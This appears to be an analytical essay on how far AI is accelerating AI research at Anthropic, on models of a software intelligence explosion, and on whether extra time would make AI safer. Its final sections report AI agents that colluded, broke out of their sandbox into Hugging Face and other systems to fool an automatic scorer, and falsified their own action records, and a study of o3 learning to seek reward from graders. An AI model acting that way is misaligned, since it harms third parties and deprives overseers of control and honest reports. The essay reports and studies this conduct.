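That leaves better algorithms, data and training methods, which could have come from AI but could also have come from Anthropic hiring more researchers, giving them more compute for experiments, or having an unusually good idea. A new technique can produce an acceleration as large as the one at Anthropic. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.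 Those models improved roughly two to three times as fast as models without reasoning.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The interviews and Anthropic's own analyses presumably informed the figure, but outsiders can't check how METR got from them to 80%.

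The percentage is also easy to misread. Suppose that progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be multiplying the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. If progress were instead 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's multiplier would be about 1.2, and if it were 3 times as fast, about 2.1. The size of that multiplier affects whether Anthropic has crossed the acceleration threshold in its safety policy, as Cotra thinks it has.

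### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One reason is that cheap labour gets used on less valuable jobs. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so Claude did not save the company four years of work.

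Coding is also only part of research. Suppose a ten-day project involves five days of coding and five days of work that AI can't speed up, such as deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes about 0.6 days and the whole project about 5.6, so the researcher finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, the project would still take five days, so the total speedup can't exceed a factor of two.

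This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed. This already happens at Anthropic, where people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Kwa's estimate of researchers' speed

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff must be doing to produce eight times as much code. Kwa's measure is "researcher uplift". An uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

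Kwa begins with a standard economic formula for research output *Y*:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1 − β)

Here *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and *C* rises eightfold while *N* stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This exceeds the limit of two in the ten-day example because Kwa's formula lets code partly replace other work. A researcher who can test ten ideas quickly may not need to think as hard about which two are worth testing. In the ten-day example, every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, so extra code is useless.

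The parameter σ measures how easily code can replace the rest of AI research. Nobody knows its true value, so Kwa repeated the calculation with different values.

| σ | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

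The estimated uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers should shift their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster per hour for them to produce eight times as much code. A much smaller speedup is enough if code is a good replacement, because researchers should then spend most of their time on it. These two effects almost cancel out when code output rises to about 7.4 times its earlier level, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure.

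Under Kwa's assumptions, if code could not replace any other work, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, because even instantaneous coding would only let them double their other work. Kwa takes the eightfold increase in code as evidence that code can replace some other work, but it could equally mean that much of the extra code is useless.

The choice depends on whether researchers divide their time sensibly, as Kwa assumes. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do, and the models were much weaker then. Still, people who misjudge how much AI helps them could easily spend too much time producing code with it.

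If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa calculates that the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa roughly estimates from the METR trial that it uses 1.83 times as many, which would make the real increase in code about 4.4-fold and the uplift between 1.8 and 2.1. A more sceptical reader could assume that AI writes 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and that half the resulting code has no value. The eightfold increase would then shrink to 2.7-fold, and Kwa's first formula would give an uplift of 1.6.

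Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. In reply to the worry that AI writes wordier code, Kwa points out that AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, so wordiness can't easily explain the later rise from 2.5 to 8. This is a good reply, but it doesn't address the worry that more of the code is useless, since people are more tempted to produce useless code as code gets easier to write.

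### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the speed of research and development depends on the speed of labour to the power 0.55 and the amount of compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, research becomes about 1.7 times as fast with an uplift of 2.5, and 1.3 times as fast with the sceptic's uplift of 1.6. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

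*My picture of the present in AI* had earlier given an even lower estimate, that AI was speeding up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and because better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and data.

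OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday needs a similar adjustment. If an agent's workday were as useful as a person's, which is a generous assumption, OpenAI would get 4.1 days of labour for every day a person worked. Even if that were as good as making every researcher 4.1 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula would give a research speedup of about 2.2.

The real figure is probably lower, because extra workers are less useful than faster ones when each step of a project depends on the last. If half the agents' work were useless, the same calculation would give about 1.7. Some discount seems reasonable, since OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

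Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI has sped up research labour. If better algorithms account for a doubling of overall progress, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally in finding them, so the labour speedup must be the square of that, about four to nine times. Cotra suggests a speedup of around ten times after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find.

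That is far above Kwa's 2.5. Part of the difference may be real, since Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic has had stronger models since. Kwa also assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. If it made other work just 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. But the remaining gap suggests that overall progress has less than doubled, that AI caused less of the increase, or that one of these simple models is wrong.

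Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but such reports are poor evidence. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that AI let them produce four times as much, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making everyone work four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

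Controlled trials, by contrast, can understate how much AI helps. When METR (2026) repeated its trial with developers, it left out many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and probably many of the developers keenest to use AI. METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the benefit. The problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

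### Open-ended research and other companies

METR's factor of two applies to well-specified tasks. AI agents do worse on messier ones, and METR has found that their performance drops substantially when assessors judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. AI-assisted research may also raise benchmark scores faster than general ability, because agents are best at improving what a computer can measure. Models could then be improving at open-ended work more slowly than the index suggests.

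In an Anthropic experiment from April, AI agents made a large gain on a measured task, but the gain was worth much less to the company's actual research. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a question in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

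Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. For 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, it asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. For 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI could therefore save researchers some wasted effort, but it seldom improves on their good decisions.

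Bot Mutiny also reports that, judging by METR's interviews, AI working alone does not yet produce major advances in the parts of model training that matter most. The interviewees did see "signs of life".

The assessment is even less informative about other companies, because the estimate of 1.4 includes their models but does not measure how much AI helps their researchers. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that the speedup at Google DeepMind was much lower than at its competitors, because its models were substantially worse at coding and at working as agents. It adds that the speedup could be much larger if many of Google DeepMind's staff were using Anthropic's models. A company's benefit from AI therefore depends partly on which models its researchers can use.

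## Whether automated research would keep accelerating

Anthropic's pace of progress has probably doubled, but that could be a one-time gain. A company that switches to faster coding speeds up once and then continues at the new pace. An intelligence explosion would require each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. Better AI systems speed up progress by doing more research, but further discoveries get harder as the easiest ones run out. Nobody has good enough data to know which effect would be stronger.

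### The return to research

The standard model describes a company whose AI systems do all of its research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more automated researchers, which then make the software more efficient still. If this process keeps accelerating, it is called a "software intelligence explosion", because it needs no extra hardware.

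The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research that anyone has done on the software so far. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. But the company also has twice as many AI researchers by then, so the doubling takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes

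2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last. With twice as many researchers, it takes about 0.89 times as long (1.78 / 2), so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs about 2.38 times as much research and takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

The table shows ten doublings, which would make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The four months for the first doubling is only an illustrative assumption.

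| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 19 months | 98 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.4 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months |

Mathematically, *r* = 1 is the line between an explosion and no explosion, but a company with an *r* of 1.05 would have much the same first year as one with an *r* of 0.95. An explosion that left no time to react would need *r* to stay well above 1, which can't last forever. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can only get twice as fast.

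### Estimates of the return

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued that automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, which in this model means that *r* could be above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

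The historical data behind such estimates are poor. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The estimates were very uncertain and fell on both sides of 1. They also found serious problems with the available measures of research effort and the resulting progress.

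A simple way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works if both have grown steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) assumes that both had been tripling every year, which gives an *r* of exactly 1. However, the estimates of efficiency growth it lists range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because different studies measure different stages of training. If research effort tripled each year, those figures would imply an *r* anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. According to the table, the process would soon fizzle out at the low end of that range and make a thousandfold gain in about a year at the high end.

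In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the newest estimate and objects to a basic assumption of the standard model, that enough weak researchers are equal to a brilliant one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much research a company gets from its chips, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow the research down, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. In this model, AI never has to take over every task, so an explosion could start before research parity.

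Each kind of improvement has its own return, and both must be above 1 for research to keep accelerating. Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and an efficiency return of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In the simple formula, a return of 1.07 would make each doubling take about 96% as long as the last. Each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the last at the low end of the efficiency interval, and two-thirds as long at the high end.

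An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which leaves the outcome very uncertain. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast software has been getting more efficient. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate could also be too high. It relies on METR's time horizons, which are a poor guide to how well AI does open-ended research. If the tasks left to people are mainly open-ended, AI may take them over more slowly than estimated.

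### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability. With an *r* of 1, those points would have to double the company's research effort to produce the next doubling of efficiency, or raise research effort by about 15% per point.

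Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little proven effect on engineers' productivity. Even if AI had since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, the gain would be only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues still expect the gain per point to be rising.

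The calculation dates from September, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. To reach 15% per point over the same 16 points, researchers would need to be about 12 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of that size. But they are using newer models, so the gain is spread over more than 16 points, and making researchers 12 times as productive raises total research effort by less than 12 times. The newer figures bring Anthropic closer to the threshold, but they are not good evidence that the company has crossed it.

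### When experiments hold up research

If a company had a million automated researchers and the same chips as before, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Whether this would stop research from accelerating depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A good researcher can sometimes avoid a large experiment by designing a clever small one, or by seeing that an idea will fail.

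Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa applied to code and other research work. When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so a company with enough of one can manage with little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either limits the whole process. The table shows how much research effort would grow if a company added researchers but no compute, assuming the two start out equally important.

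| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

At a σ of 0.5, adding researchers can never more than double the company's research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved that a fixed staff of humans could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible.

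The middle case also makes an explosion harder. At a σ of 1, twice as many researchers produce only 1.4 times as much research, so *r* would have to be above 2 for each doubling to take less time than the last. The threshold is lower if the researchers also get smarter, because doubling efficiency would then more than double the useful labour.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate, 2.58, would make researchers and compute good substitutes. Their second, −0.10, is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

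The estimates conflict because they measure compute differently. The first counts raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while companies spent a growing share of their money on it. If raw compute is what matters, companies were replacing researchers with chips. The second counts experiments at close to full scale. Frontier models grew so much that the price of these experiments rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if researchers couldn't do their work without them.

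Which estimate is better therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts what will happen in a frontier model, companies can run a thousand times as many tests. Human researchers already do some of this, so AI systems would have to do it better than people to ease the bottleneck further.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the results. But researchers know little about the ratio, and it may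 well have changed over the decade, which would affect the second estimate most.

### What Anthropic's acceleration adds

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's newer assessment rules out the most pessimistic views about compute, because extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute had started out equally important, no amount of extra labour could have done much more than double the pace. Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will limit research later, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

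This argument works only if labour caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks more compute for experiments is a likely cause. If so, Anthropic may have avoided the bottleneck by buying more compute. A company can keep doing that while its budget grows, but the standard model assumes it can't.

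In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A share can't exceed 100%, so this growth can't continue for long. Some of the recent acceleration could come from companies moving compute to a more productive use, which would raise the pace of research but not keep raising it.

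Better algorithms may also help less when hardware is fixed. Some past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in very large training runs, so a company that couldn't build larger models might gain little from future improvements. On the other hand, Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. METR had access to confidential evidence on this question, so its view deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but a bottleneck that appears only at five times the old pace of research might not be visible at twice the old pace.

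### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra drew a much stronger conclusion the day after METR's report appeared, writing that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. She called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

The argument starts from Cotra's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's research labour roughly ten times as fast. That labour would produce better models, which would speed up labour again, so a researcher who now does a year's work in a month would soon do it in less.

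Progress over the next year would depend heavily on whether the pace kept rising. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old rate, the year would bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace also doubled every six months, it would bring a little over four years of progress, and if it doubled every three months, almost eleven. The last case would roughly match the more extreme explosion that Davidson and Houlden gave a 20% chance, although their estimate concerned progress from software alone.

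Even eleven years of progress might not produce superintelligence. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks the resulting systems would be broadly capable, as people are.

Cotra's forecast needs several assumptions to hold together:

- METR is right that progress has roughly doubled, and that AI is the main reason it is still this fast.
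- Labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and more labour keeps helping as it outgrows compute.
- Each round of better models speeds up labour enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
- Progress in AI research carries over to every other field.

The third assumption is the most doubtful because, by Cotra's own reasoning, faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. AI would therefore have to speed up labour more and more just to keep progress at twice the old rate. If the uplift stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually slow. Evidence that AI is helping researchers more each month would not by itself show that an explosion had begun, because the pace of progress could still be steady.

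The second assumption is a reasonable compromise between Whitfill and Wu's estimates, given that the data don't show which is right. But it makes the third assumption harder to satisfy, because *r* would then have to be above 2 unless better models were also worth more per copy. They almost certainly are worth more, but no one knows by how much.

The fourth assumption is more about the breadth of AI's abilities than the speed of research. Tadepalli points out that METR studied the automation of AI research and has no evidence on whether automated researchers could quickly build systems that excel at everything else. Those systems might need data from other fields that AI researchers can't generate. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think rapid progress in the near term is more likely on narrow, easily checked tasks than on broad abilities.

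Acceleration could also come in bursts. If AI is good at improving only some of a model's algorithms, progress will speed up until the others hold it back. John Schulman described a similar pattern to Patel in September (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He said each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after about a month of use. He thought research doesn't explode because each model's weakest abilities still slow it down, and he couldn't predict how many more times this cycle would repeat.

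In Cotra's extrapolation, the trend would reach superintelligence in a year if it compounded. Because the trend is new and nobody has found what would stop it, this is a good reason to take a very fast explosion seriously. It is not enough to expect one on that schedule, since it is much weaker evidence than a measured rate of compounding, which would take several successive models to establish.

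### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Other forecasters also changed their minds after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. According to Tadepalli, their estimates of the chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 range from 35% to 65%.

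In the November debate on Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at over 50%. The figure for Erdil was around 20%, and his own range was 10% to 20% over the next three years.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software alone can keep AI research accelerating when compute is fixed and the only new data comes from AI. Erdil sees too little evidence that it can. Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate a lot once AI does all the research, and he expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn something, to then "melt away relatively quickly". The explosion they are debating might fit ten years of progress into six months, which would require software to become many orders of magnitude more efficient before the gains ran out.

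Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This is compatible with a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, because a median only divides the possibilities in half. Erdil can think there is a one-in-five chance of a very fast path and that automation will probably take much longer if that path doesn't exist. Erdil also expects progress in the near term, including AI that by the end of 2027 can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

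Their forecasts are closer than they sound. Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 20% would move to 50% after seeing evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Two or three surprisingly good models could be enough evidence. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't show that Kokotajlo is closer to the truth, because the simulations behind it leave out shortages of compute for experiments and set no deadline for the explosion.

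Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that either figure calls for a plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. A plan for a 20% chance might reasonably put more weight on preparation and less on an immediate halt than a plan for a 50% chance. Both would have to be ready before 2029, because a plan finished in 2035 would be useless in the case that worries them.

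### Observations that would separate the views

The most useful figure would be the rate at which frontier software is getting more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for everything else in the model combined. Companies could calculate the rate from the training compute and capabilities of each recent AI model, but they have published little about training compute since 2024.

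They would also need to disclose how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether faster progress came from a strong feedback loop or a bigger budget. If Anthropic's pace doubled again in 2027 while its compute for experiments and for running AI researchers grew no faster than before, that would be hard to explain without strong feedback, and Erdil ought to raise the 20% considerably. If the pace stayed at 2x despite much better models and more compute, Kokotajlo ought to lower his figure.

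An experiment could test more directly whether compute is a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and experiment compute teams receive, using AI labour to keep the cost down. If a team with ten times as many AI agents and no extra compute made much faster progress, that would suggest thinking can replace experiments to a useful extent. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Their answers would be rough, but they already make such choices when they set budgets.

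A company could test the strength of the feedback in a similar way the next time it finishes a model. It would give the new model to a random half of its research teams, leave the others with the old one, and compare their progress after a few months. If the new model scored three points higher on the Epoch index, the teams using it would have to do about 50% more research than the others to reach Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. Staff would dislike being left with the old model. Useful ideas would also spread between the teams, so the comparison would probably understate the gain.

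Models' progress outside AI research would help test the last step to superintelligence. If models kept getting better at training other models but made little progress in fields with slow or ambiguous feedback, Tadepalli's doubts about 2027 would look right, even if AI research were accelerating sharply. Rapid gains in those fields without much new human data would support Kokotajlo's view.

Waiting to see whether the doublings get shorter is a riskier test. If the first doubling under full automation took four months, the fourth would take a little under three months at an *r* of 1.2 and almost seven at an *r* of 0.8. Careful measurement could detect that difference. But at an *r* of 2, the fourth doubling would take about six weeks, and by its end the company's software would be 16 times as efficient as when full automation began.

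## Whether extra time would make AI safer

If AI that matched the best researchers sharply accelerated AI research, safety researchers might have only weeks to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaced it. People who want a delay think safety work is already falling behind, and an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is some of their best evidence. Extra time would help only if researchers could use it to understand why models carry out attacks like this and how to stop them.

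### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into its servers.

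According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. The agents assumed the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had set up no such check, and answers that the agents worked out within hours would have passed.

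The agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but METR found that they joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly took part. Some risked ruining their own attempt at the test by running experiments to get information for the rest, though many of these agents already thought they could not pass. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

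Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13. Amodei writes that the attack hurt nobody and had minimal economic cost. The agents also used computers rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. METR did not assess how far the break-ins went.

OpenAI later disclosed an early warning sign, which was that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. For about two months, either nobody at the company noticed or the staff's response failed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so delaying public releases would not have prevented the attack. METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across the major developers, though Amodei describes the ones outside OpenAI as less severe.

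LeCun's explanation that the sandboxes leaked is correct but incomplete. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the investigators think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Companies also want to sell agents that work outside sandboxes.

METR's investigation did not cover the most important questions, which are how training produced this behaviour, how to fix it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and they substantially revised their report after each return visit. The extra days helped them understand what had happened, but understanding why will take much longer.

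### How training can teach the wrong motive

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automatic, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might learn to pursue what its developers want, or to pursue high scores. Either way, it would behave the same as long as the grader rewarded what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies each of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents in which the reverse was true. They then gave each copy a coding task in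 which it had to choose between finishing it and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes. It also sided with the grader more often across 14 coding evaluations. Its behaviour changed much less when the choice was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so the training had not simply made it more suggestible. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on tests became more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes.

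The researchers planted the beliefs through training because a model may recognise a written test. In one case where they stated the preferences openly, a model said it would side with the users because graders would reward that. Ordinary tests of good behaviour could have the same problem. A model that aims for high scores will do well on them, so its score will be weak evidence of what it would do when nobody was grading it.

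These versions of o3 never reached customers, and newer models have had different training. Safety training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach a model what graders reward in the situations the training covers. The tendency also may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too limited to produce the tendency, or something particular to OpenAI's training may have caused it in o3.

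Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, for the same purpose. For a model that chooses among a fixed set of responses, the simplest version is

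change in the average level of a trait = Cov(*w*, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly a response shows the trait, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of that response, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when *s* and *w* tend to rise together. Suppose half of a model's responses involve guessing what the grader wants. If training makes those responses 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the share that involve guessing rises from 50% to 60%. The guessing spreads as long as it tends to occur in responses that score well, even if nobody rewards the guessing itself.

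Varied training could make this worse, because guessing what the grader wants helps on almost every kind of task, while a narrower trick helps on only one. The framework therefore predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, will favour general strategies such as seeking reward. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, enough variety can likewise make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

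If the prediction holds for frontier models, companies will strengthen the wrong motive as they broaden training to make models more capable. That would be a specific reason for capabilities to improve faster than safety. More time would not fix this problem unless companies also changed how they trained their models.

Reward-seeking probably doesn't fully explain the July attack. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misbehaviour by current models increasingly looks like an attempt to do well in training and tests, and the lengths the agents went to to fool a scorer fit that pattern. But a model that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help the other agents.

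### One or two years, or many

Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to be worth studying. He now expects a lot from an extra year or two of alignment work because he sees current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

The July attack supports Amodei on the first point, because no model from 2023 could have organised anything like it. But the gold mine weakens his case against a pause, because researchers have less need for stronger models if current ones could keep them busy almost indefinitely. He could reply that new problems appear as models improve. For example, anyone who had studied only the early version of o3 would have seen a difference of 16 points and might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

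Lifland still thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence.

Part of the disagreement could be about how much risk is acceptable, and both sides could be right about what extra time would achieve. Suppose, for example, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and that each year of safety work halves it. After two years the risk would be 5%, which Amodei could fairly call a great reduction. Reducing it to 1% would take more than four years, and reaching 0.1% would take nearly eight.

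However, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland notes that Amodei says little about needing an international agreement to achieve this. Mowshowitz interprets Amodei as believing that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that the same approach will work for superintelligence.

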